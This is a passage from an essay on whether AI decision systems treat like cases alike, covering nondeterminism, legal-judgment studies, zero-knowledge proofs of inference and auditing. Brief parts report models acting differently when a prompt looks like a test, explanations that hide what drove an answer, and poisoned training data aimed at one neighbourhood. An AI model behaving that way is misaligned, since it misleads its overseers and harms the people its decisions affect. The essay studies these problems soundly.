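These tiny rounding differences can change which word a model writes when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two answers to the same question that were identical up to a certain word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and continued the answer from there. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found in four small models that rounding mostly changes probabilities between 10% and 90% and has much less effect on those near 0% or 100%.

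Hardware and batch size can have a large effect on a model's accuracy when it produces a long chain of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 12 combinations of the two, always at a temperature of zero. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a short mathematics competition and only about 1 point on a larger set of 500 problems. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of this variation, but needs more memory and computation.

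Whether such a system is repeatable depends on what counts as its input. The server would produce the same answers if it received exactly the same batch of requests. But if the home-care agency used a language model to set hours, the man would control only his own questionnaire, and his hours could depend on how many other forms arrived at the same moment. An outsider can reproduce the visa lottery from its random numbers, but to reproduce his award the man would need to know how the server had batched the requests, which a commercial provider is unlikely to tell him.

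Engineers can solve this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This *batch-invariant* method is slower because the software can no longer choose the quickest way to divide the work. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the slowdown on a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the server had to use the slower method for all 11, and its output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why engineers mostly use the method for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) later tried to recover the lost speed.

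Halving output would be expensive for a popular chatbot service, but a home-care agency that assesses a few thousand people a month could run the computer overnight. The agency therefore has little excuse for letting its awards depend on server traffic.

But the agency would need enough control over the computers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that customers of a hosted service usually can't remove this variation by fixing the random seed. The problem grows when a model works as an *agent* that looks things up and takes actions. In a refund dispute, an agent might check the customer's account in one run and pass the case to a person in another. The database might also change between runs. To repeat such a decision, the operator must have saved everything the model read, including its search results.

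### Twenty answers to one legal question

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often language models change their decision when asked the same legal question repeatedly. It used 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. A language model summarised each case in five paragraphs, with invented names and the best arguments for each side. Three models from late 2024 then answered each question 20 times, with identical wording and the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured different parties in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

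These figures count a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed. A model that favours one party 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of giving 20 identical answers, so the count includes questions on which a model rarely changes its answer as well as those on which it is evenly split. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions on which only a few answers differed. Still, a litigant could get one of those unusual answers and have no way of knowing it.

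A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. The inconsistency is hard to detect from a model's reasons, because an official who checked only one answer would see a competent argument for it.

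The cases were deliberately hard ones that had split the judges, and the models are now two years old. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a yes-or-no verdict on 100 moral scenarios. Each model answered three times with its reasoning mode on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting. Within each mode, a model gave inconsistent verdicts on zero to seven scenarios. This suggests that newer models are fairly stable on ordinary questions, but three repeats miss much of the variation that 20 would find, and all five models agreed on 79 of the scenarios anyway.

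An operator can reduce the variation by asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of texts 50 times with random sampling turned on. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and 11 votes were enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. But voting helps least in the closest cases. A claimant whom the model favours 90% of the time will almost certainly win a majority of 11 votes, while one it favours 60% of the time has about a 25% chance of losing.

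### The same facts in other words

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still treat like cases differently if its answer depends on how people describe them. Two claimants with the same needs will almost certainly word their letters differently, and the model may then decide their claims differently.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Another model then rewrote the stories in 11 ways, and the four models judged them again, giving 129,156 judgments in all. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories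 and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. In one version, for instance, a story about "I" became a story about "the main person". For comparison, when the models judged the original story three times, between 4% and 13% of the stories got at least one different verdict, depending on the model. (The temperature was 0.4, so the models still had some deliberate randomness.)

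van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond this background noise. The comparison is somewhat generous to the models. The background figure counts a story if any of three runs differed, while the 7.5% comes from judging each edited story once. On average 8.3% of the original stories had a dissenting run, so only about a third of that, or 2.8% of individual judgments, went against the majority. The small edits therefore probably did change some verdicts. The effect of point of view is too large for this to matter much, though the study also adapted its instructions to the format of the story, which may account for part of it.

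A small change in wording can change a model's verdict. In one story, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. A person might also find him less sympathetic after that sentence, but it adds no information about what he did.

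Suppose the home-care agency gives a model a written account of each claimant's needs. One man writes, "I can't get out of bed without help." A caseworker writes of another, "The claimant reports difficulty rising unaided." If the model's output depends on whether the account is in the first or third person, the two men may get different hours of care for the same problem. The agency could reduce this risk by using the model only to extract the facts into a fixed form, then calculating the hours with an ordinary formula. The model might still extract different facts from the two accounts, but someone could check the form and correct it.

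The models' verdicts also depend on how the instructions are written. On 100 of the original stories, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the answers, and moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Four models designed to reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across such variations. An agency that uses one prompt for everybody avoids treating people differently in this way, but its choice of prompt can then decide real cases as arbitrarily as the bank's random seed. For example, some of the American humanities grants might not have been cancelled if Justin Fox had asked ChatGPT to explain before it answered yes or no.

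Madur found more reassuring results in the newer models. Each model judged ten pairs of moral scenarios, where both scenarios in a pair described the same situation in different words. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs, in both modes. But with only ten pairs, a model that changed its verdict on 7.5% of paraphrases, the rate for small edits in the older models, would still match on at least nine about 83% of the time. So the result doesn't show that the newer models are steadier under small edits, and the test didn't include changes in point of view.

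Madur also wrote ten scenarios, in three versions each, that differed only in personal details such as a character's race, religion, age or occupation. With reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three scenarios and GPT-5.5 on two. With it on, each was inconsistent on one. Claude and Gemini were inconsistent on one in either mode. The improvement could be due to chance, since there were only ten scenarios. Some details, such as a criminal record, might also justify a different verdict in some situations.

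### One principle across different cases

A model could answer each question the same way every time and still apply conflicting principles to different questions, as the robotaxi firm did with its two weights for a pedestrian's injury. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) comes closest to testing for this. It examines whether a model contradicts itself when reasoning within one school of ethics, and reports contradiction rates of up to 78%.

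Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios, such as whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the style of each of three schools: deontology, which judges acts by duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by results; and virtue ethics, which judges them by the character they express. They gave every prompt to three small models that anyone can download, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They then translated the answers into formulas with symbols for "necessary", "possible" and "obligatory", and looked for conflicts between each pair of answers in a set of three.

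The 78% comes from the dementia scenario with the deontological prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted (three pairs for each of three models). Across the study, the published tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%. Under virtue ethics, three of 36 pairs conflicted.

The prompts also differed more than the word "consistency" suggests. One describes lying to the mother as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth, and includes the question "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and includes the same question. Both appeal to duty, but they support opposite conclusions, and the question refers to opposite acts. A model that is easily swayed by wording will do badly on these prompts. That is a real weakness, but it is closer to framing sensitivity than to holding two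 principles at once.

Translating the answers into logic adds some doubtful conflicts. In one of Llama's answers, whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm and long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these as inconsistent because the formula for the first describes a fact and the formula for the second an obligation. Most readers would think the two answers mean much the same thing, and both are sympathetic to the lie.

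A more direct test would measure the weight a model gives to the same harm in different settings. For example, researchers could ask how many weekly hours of care a model would move from one person to another to prevent a pressure sore, and vary the numbers until its answer changed. If it would move five hours when the sore is described in a medical report but only one when it appears in a complaint, its tradeoffs are incoherent, and the size of the gap would measure how incoherent they are. The 78% figure doesn't measure this, and three small models are a poor guide to the large ones that agencies would be more likely to buy.

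### How consistent are people?

Whether these failures should rule out a model depends partly on who would otherwise decide. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company whose underwriters separately priced the same invented cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, as when one quotes $7,250 and the other $12,750. Among staff who valued claims, the median difference was 43%.

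The American asylum figures mentioned earlier come from *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag. The judges who approved 5% and 88% of claims both heard claims by Colombians in the same Miami court, so it is hard to believe that one simply saw much stronger cases.

Kahneman and his co-authors separate differences between people's judgments from *occasion noise*, the variation in one person's judgments from one time to another. An agency that replaces its officials with one model removes the differences between them but risks the persistent errors that Tasioulas warned about. The model's answers also vary from run to run, which is similar to occasion noise. The change is probably a good one if the model is accurate and the old officials varied as much as the underwriters did, but it is harder to judge when nobody has measured the model's accuracy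 or the officials' variation.

### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

In two experiments, the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran compared how models and judges decided the same cases. For *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they reused an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann ran with 61 American federal judges. In the case, a woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 but Nebraska law doesn't, so the amount she can receive depends on which state's law applies.

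Klerman and Spamann asked some judges to decide as if they sat in Wyoming, where a clear rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others decided as if they sat in South Dakota, where a vaguer standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people had lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people deserved more sympathy, so a character might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another. Together, these variations produced eight versions of the case.

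Posner and Saran gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, the same papers 25 times for each version, with its randomness on. They repeated the experiment with other models:

| Who decided | Followed the prescribed law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

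GPT-5 gave the same ruling in all 25 runs of every version, whether or not the injured woman was sympathetic. This is strong evidence of both repeatability and like treatment on this question. But the case papers set out the facts clearly in an earlier judge's findings, so GPT-5 didn't have to extract them from conflicting accounts.

GPT-4.1 was just as consistent. In every run, it applied the law of the state where the two people had lived, whether the court was in South Dakota or Wyoming, so it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. An auditor who checked only whether it decided similar cases the same way would have found no problem.

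The judges' 52% measures how often they followed the law, not how often they agreed with one another. In one version, 82% of them departed from the prescribed law, so most of them agreed. The published results for the eight versions imply that two judges reading the same papers would reach the same ruling about two-thirds of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from coin flips, but the result still often depended on which judge got the case.

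### Is following the rule every time better judging?

The other experiment makes the judges look worse. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, an appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided in a study by Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal was based on a real war crimes trial, and the legal issue was whether a commander is guilty of aiding crimes only if he specifically directed his help towards them. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. These details were irrelevant to the legal issue, but the judges treated the first defendant more favourably and gave too little weight to precedent. Law students and GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent.

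Upholding a man's conviction because he is unpleasant is hard to defend when the court would have reversed it for a nicer man. GPT-4o and the students did better than the judges on this point.

In the car crash case, sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges, who seem instead to have disliked the cap. If they had followed the prescribed law, 46% would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. They also departed from the law more often when it allowed more discretion. The gap was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard.

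Posner and Saran are unsure that these departures were errors. They think Klerman and Spamann read South Dakota law too narrowly, since it lets a court consider several connections between a state and a case, and perhaps even which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. If South Dakota law permits that reasoning, the judge exercised lawful discretion, and the true gap between judges and GPT-5 is smaller than 48 points. GPT-5's perfect score on the South Dakota cases would then show that it always chose one of several lawful answers.

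This doesn't explain the Wyoming cases, where the rule left no such choice. When the accident was in Kansas and the plaintiff was sympathetic, about two-thirds of the judges did not apply the Kansas cap. But only about eight judges decided each version, and they had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to help them. Some may have confused the two states. Posner and Saran also accept that running GPT-5 200 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling 200 judges.

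More broadly, they doubt whether a court should want perfect obedience at all. Legal realists argue that judges depart from formal rules for moral or practical reasons, and that this helps the law develop and keeps the public willing to accept it. On that view, a judge who always follows the rule could damage the legal system. The cap gives this argument some support. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down because it violated the right to a jury trial. GPT-5, working from the original papers, applied the cap whenever the written law required it.

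Yet the judges in the experiment can't easily claim credit for doing justice, because most of their opinions never mentioned how the cap would affect the plaintiff. If a judge avoids a rule because it is unjust but gives another reason, an appeal court can't examine the real reason and the next plaintiff can't rely on it. The Kansas Supreme Court changed the law openly and for everybody, but a judge who quietly chose Nebraska law helped only one woman. Another woman with the same injuries got a third as much from a different judge.

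Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide like the professional judges. They suspect that models learn an idealised picture of judging, because published opinions and textbooks describe judges as following the law and seldom mention other motives. If so, training a model on more opinions won't teach it when to depart from a rule. Posner and Saran also doubt that voters would accept a judge they could not influence through appointments.

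If the home-care agency has a good rule, it would do better on most benefit claims with a decision-maker like GPT-5 than with one like the judges, because two people with the same needs would at least get the same hours. But GPT-5's record shows only that it applies a clear rule to clear facts. That record gives no reason to expect the model to identify a claimant the rule failed to foresee, such as the amputee with no "foot problems". The agency could have the model apply the rule and list awards that look unusually harsh, so that an official can consider exceptions.

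## Can anyone prove that a system applied one rule to everyone?

Posner and Saran could show that GPT-5 decided the car crash case consistently because they ran the case through it 200 times themselves. The man who lost 20 hours of home care can't do that, because he sees only his own form and award. The agency may be telling the truth when it says it applied one formula to everyone, but he can't check.

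The agency could publish its software and everyone's forms, but the forms contain medical details. Some operators also have good reasons to keep a rule secret, as a tax authority does when it chooses whom to audit. Even if the agency published everything, the man might still wonder whether an official had ignored the formula in his case. Kroll and colleagues describe a way for an operator to prove that it applied one rule to everyone without revealing the rule or the data.

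### Sealing the rule in advance

The operator starts by publishing a *cryptographic commitment* to its software, which works like a sealed envelope. Typically, a computer combines the file with a long secret random number and calculates a short string, called a hash, from the two. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that gives the same one. The operator can print the hash in a newspaper and keep the software secret. If a court later wants to know what the rule was, the operator hands over the file and the random number, and anyone can check them against the newspaper. (Without the random number, an outsider could uncover a secret score between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities.)

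When the man's form arrives, the agency commits to his answers and then to his award. It now has three commitments: *A* to the formula, *B* to his answers and *C* to his award of 30 hours. It gives him a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the formula in *A*, applied to the answers in *B*, produces the award in *C*, but reveals nothing else about them. His neighbour gets a proof too. If both proofs refer to the same *A*, the agency used the same formula for both men.

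The proof also stops the agency from sealing gibberish or a formula it never uses. With commitments alone, nobody would discover the deception until a court demanded to see what the agency had sealed.

If the rule involves chance, the software calculates all its random numbers from one seed, so that others can repeat the draw. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining several sources to make the seed, such as a number the operator committed to long before, a number from a trusted outsider and something the applicant supplies. The operator must also fix the order of the applications before it learns the seed. Otherwise it could work out which places in the queue will win and give them to applicants it favors.

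### The visa lottery, step by step

The US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery offers 50,000 visas a year. The department groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order, and takes a set number from the top of each list. It then screens the winners. Some applicants suspect that the department favours people who have helped the United States, and that suspicion can expose winners to reprisals at home.

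Publishing the code would not let anyone repeat the draw, because the program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system. The department can't publish the applicants' names either. If it published record numbers instead, it could wait for the draw and then assign the winning numbers to people it liked.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, well before the draw, along with a commitment to every application. The seed could combine a number the department had already committed to with one drawn at a public ceremony. Afterwards, the department would publish a zero-knowledge proof that running the committed software on the committed applications gave the announced results.

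A dishonest department might still add applications from people who don't exist. If one of them won, the department could give the visa to anyone it chose, and the proof would be valid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and point to research on secure voting, which has to deal with fake ballots.

The proof doesn't show that the software is correct. The lottery for the 2012 fiscal year initially produced wrong results because of programming errors and lax management. A department can seal a faulty program and then prove that it ran that program faithfully, so Kroll and colleagues also want an oversight body to check the code against the statute.

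The home-care agency could likewise prove that its formula correctly processed a form recording that an amputee had no foot problems. The coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers could give every runner a valid proof that the coach applied the same rule to everyone. Sealing the rule early protects people less in the home-care case than in the lottery, because the agency already has a file on the man and could write a line aimed at him into the rule before sealing it. The agency could also prove that the rule has a particular property, such as giving the same result if a person's gender were reversed, but only if somebody thinks of that property first.

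### What it costs to prove a large model

An operator can easily prove that it used a formula that adds up a few dozen points. Proving this for a language model is harder, because the operator has to account for the billions of multiplications and additions the model performs for every token.

Many proof systems handle these sums with a method called *sumcheck*. Suppose an operator claims that the expression 1 + 3*x* + 2*y* + 4*xy*, added up over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, comes to 18. A checker can test this as follows:

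1. The operator adds up over *y* alone and sends her the result, 4 + 10*x*. She checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 14, add up to 18.
2. She picks a random *x*, say 5, where that line gives 54. The operator puts 5 into the expression and sends 16 + 22*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 38, which add up to 54.
3. She picks a random *y*, say 2, where the new line gives 60, and checks that the original expression also gives 60 when *x* is 5 and *y* is 2.

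An operator who claimed that the total was 20 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random *x* from a large enough range, the false line will almost certainly give a false value, which step 3 will expose. The method saves nothing with four cases, but each extra variable doubles the number of cases and adds only one round, so 30 rounds can check a sum of over a billion terms. The operator still has to work through every term, so making a proof takes much more computation than checking it.

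Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every new token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that newer systems prove a whole answer at once. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens, so proving the 2,000-token answer this way should take about 13 minutes.

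The computation needed for these proofs has since fallen much further. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Solberg says can handle a model with about 400 billion parameters.

| System | Parameters | Proving time per token | Hides the parameters? |
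|---|---|---|---|
| System cited in *DiFR* (2025) | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 0.02 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, with 16 billion active per token | 0.01 seconds | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the table shows only the rough trend. Proving is still much slower than running the model. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long with Sable. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

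A public agency may be able to afford this. Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. If the home-care agency made 5,000 assessments of that length a month, the proofs would cost $320 and occupy one chip for a little over five days. Each proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters, a total the agency would reach in four months at 5,000 a month. The agency would therefore have to use a model whose parameters are already public, and show the proofs to an auditor rather than post them online. FlashProve hides the parameters, but by default it proves only one token of a reply. This is a serious limit for a chatbot, but less so for an agency that needs only a yes or no.

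Song (2026) raises a more basic objection in *FlashProve-Next*. These systems prove the output of a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, while companies normally run a version that uses rounded decimals. In one of Solberg's tests, the copy and the original had the same top choice for the next token only 86.3% of the time. A proof about the copy is therefore weak evidence of what a customer received from the original. The home-care agency could avoid the problem by making its decisions with the copy, if the copy is good enough. This would also remove the rounding differences that make ordinary models vary from run to run.

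Song proposes checking random parts of the calculation that the company ran. At the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check might catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but changing a single token can turn an approval into a refusal. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also gives up some certainty for speed. Its method commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one, but it then reveals only the values along a path through the network.

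### Where did the model come from?

Even a perfect proof that a sealed model produced an answer doesn't show how the operator made the model. An engineer might have slipped a few hundred false records into the training data so that the model marks down people from one neighbourhood. The operator could then seal that model and apply it to everyone.

Programmers have a related problem with ordinary software, because a published program may not match its published source code. They solve it with a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants to extend this to trained models. An auditor would need the exact training data, the code, the settings, the random seeds and hardware details. If she retrained the model and got identical parameters, she would know that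 the operator had used the data it claimed to use. She could then search that data for the false records.

Hatta cites researchers who exactly reproduced seven models, one of them commercial. But he accepts that demanding a full rebuild of a trillion-parameter model makes no sense at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and repeating only parts of the training for larger ones. Proving the training cryptographically is not yet a realistic alternative. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of retraining takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

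The bank's credit model from earlier is small enough that a regulator could reasonably ask for it to be rebuilt. The training data would include customers' private records, so the regulator would have to rebuild the model itself or appoint somebody who can keep the records confidential.

### Turning a law into code

A government might try to avoid learned models by writing the law as code. Anyone could then read the rule, and a computer could apply it identically to everyone. But whoever writes the code has to decide what the law means.

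Suppose a statute gives night-time care to anyone who "lives alone and cannot turn over in bed or has a pressure sore". One programmer reads this as

lives alone AND (cannot turn over OR has a sore),

and another as

(lives alone AND cannot turn over) OR has a sore.

The two programs give the same result for everyone except people who have a sore and live with somebody, who get care under the second program but not the first. Either agency could prove that it applied its code without exception.

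Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, looked for disagreements of this kind in machine-written code. They had nine leading language models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by logical operators such as "and" and "or". Another model call matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A logic program then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half gave different answers on at least one combination. Pairs with more matching conditions were no more likely to agree.

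One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which restricts systems that infer people's race from their faces or other physical data. Vernie and Grabmair describe a company selling such a system to the police. The Act makes an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Four of the models' trees treated any use by the police as exempt and allowed the system. The other four also required the data to have been lawfully acquired, and prohibited it. European officials and civil society groups disagree about the same wording.

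Other disagreements were plain mistakes. In a rule on unfair contract terms, one model required two conditions where the law needs only one.

The models were given each provision without the definitions, guidance or case law that a lawyer would consult, so their outputs might agree more often with better materials. But better materials would not have settled the police case, because the experts are divided too. An official who approves the code chooses one side of a legal dispute, and needs to know that. Comparing several versions is a good way to find such choices before the code is used to decide anyone's case, although it can't detect a mistake that every model makes.

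### Logs and test cases

Without cryptographic proofs, an operator can still keep a useful log, which would store each decision's input, the exact version of the software, any random seed and the result. The version matters because organisations change software under pressure. Kroll and colleagues note that many American jurisdictions require certified software in voting machines, but that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions to fix bugs or add features.

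An operator can rewrite its own log after a complaint. It could prevent this at almost no cost by publishing a hash of the log every evening. The hash would not show that the log was accurate when the operator wrote it, so an auditor should also rerun some of the decisions.

Suppose the auditor reruns 200 of the agency's 5,000 monthly assessments, chosen at random. If staff had quietly altered 100 awards, she would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If they had altered only the man's award, her chance of finding it would be 4%. Spot checks are therefore a good way to find widespread irregularities, but they would probably miss a single award altered out of spite. Kroll and colleagues' scheme instead gives each person their own proof.

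An outsider who can't see the records can submit pairs of cases that differ in one respect. In a study that Kroll and colleagues cite, testers bargained for cars using the same strategy, and dealers offered women and minorities worse prices than white men. In another study, researchers changed the gender on simulated web users' profiles and found that this affected who saw advertisements for high-paying jobs. They could not tell why, or whether the result would hold elsewhere.

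Paired tests can reveal unequal treatment but can't rule it out. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has over a billion possible combinations of answers, so a tester would almost certainly miss a line of code that singled out people of one sex, born in one month, in one postcode. Software can also be written to detect a test and comply only during it, as Volkswagen's engine software was for emissions tests. Language models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how they treat real people.

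### Can the model explain itself?

Salem's warning about government agencies also applies to models, because the reason a model gives when asked about a decision may not be the real one.

In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models several worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, even when it was wrong. They almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

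Models that reason at length before answering mention such influences more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better, but an agency would have to test that on its own cases.

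An explanation can be wrong without any attempt to deceive. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* examines how Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

An explanation is still useful because the agency can test it. Suppose the agency's model gives the man 30 hours and generates the explanation that he needs no help at night. The agency can change that answer on his form and run the model again. If the hours don't change, the explanation was wrong. If they rise to 40, night-time care does affect the award, though other things may affect it too.

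### The teachers who could not check their scores

Courts may require a public body to let people check a decision even if nobody suspects unequal treatment. The school district in Houston, Texas, used software from the company SAS to rate its teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS kept its method secret from the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores itself.

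The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith dismissed the claims that the scores were irrational and that the district had denied teachers equal protection, reasoning that the Constitution lets a government use a fairly imprecise tool. But he let the teachers go to trial on procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a secure job. A typing mistake or a bug could produce a wrong score, and the teachers had no meaningful way to find out.

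The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. Using one method for all the teachers therefore made it harder to correct a mistake about one of them.

The district settled the case before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

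Smith did not think SAS had to give up its trade secrets, since a court could strike down the district's policy without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof might also let SAS keep its secrets while proving that it had calculated a teacher's score with the same sealed program it used for everyone. SAS could separately show her the test results it had recorded for her pupils, so that she could check for any pupil who had never been in her class. She still could not tell whether the program measured good teaching.
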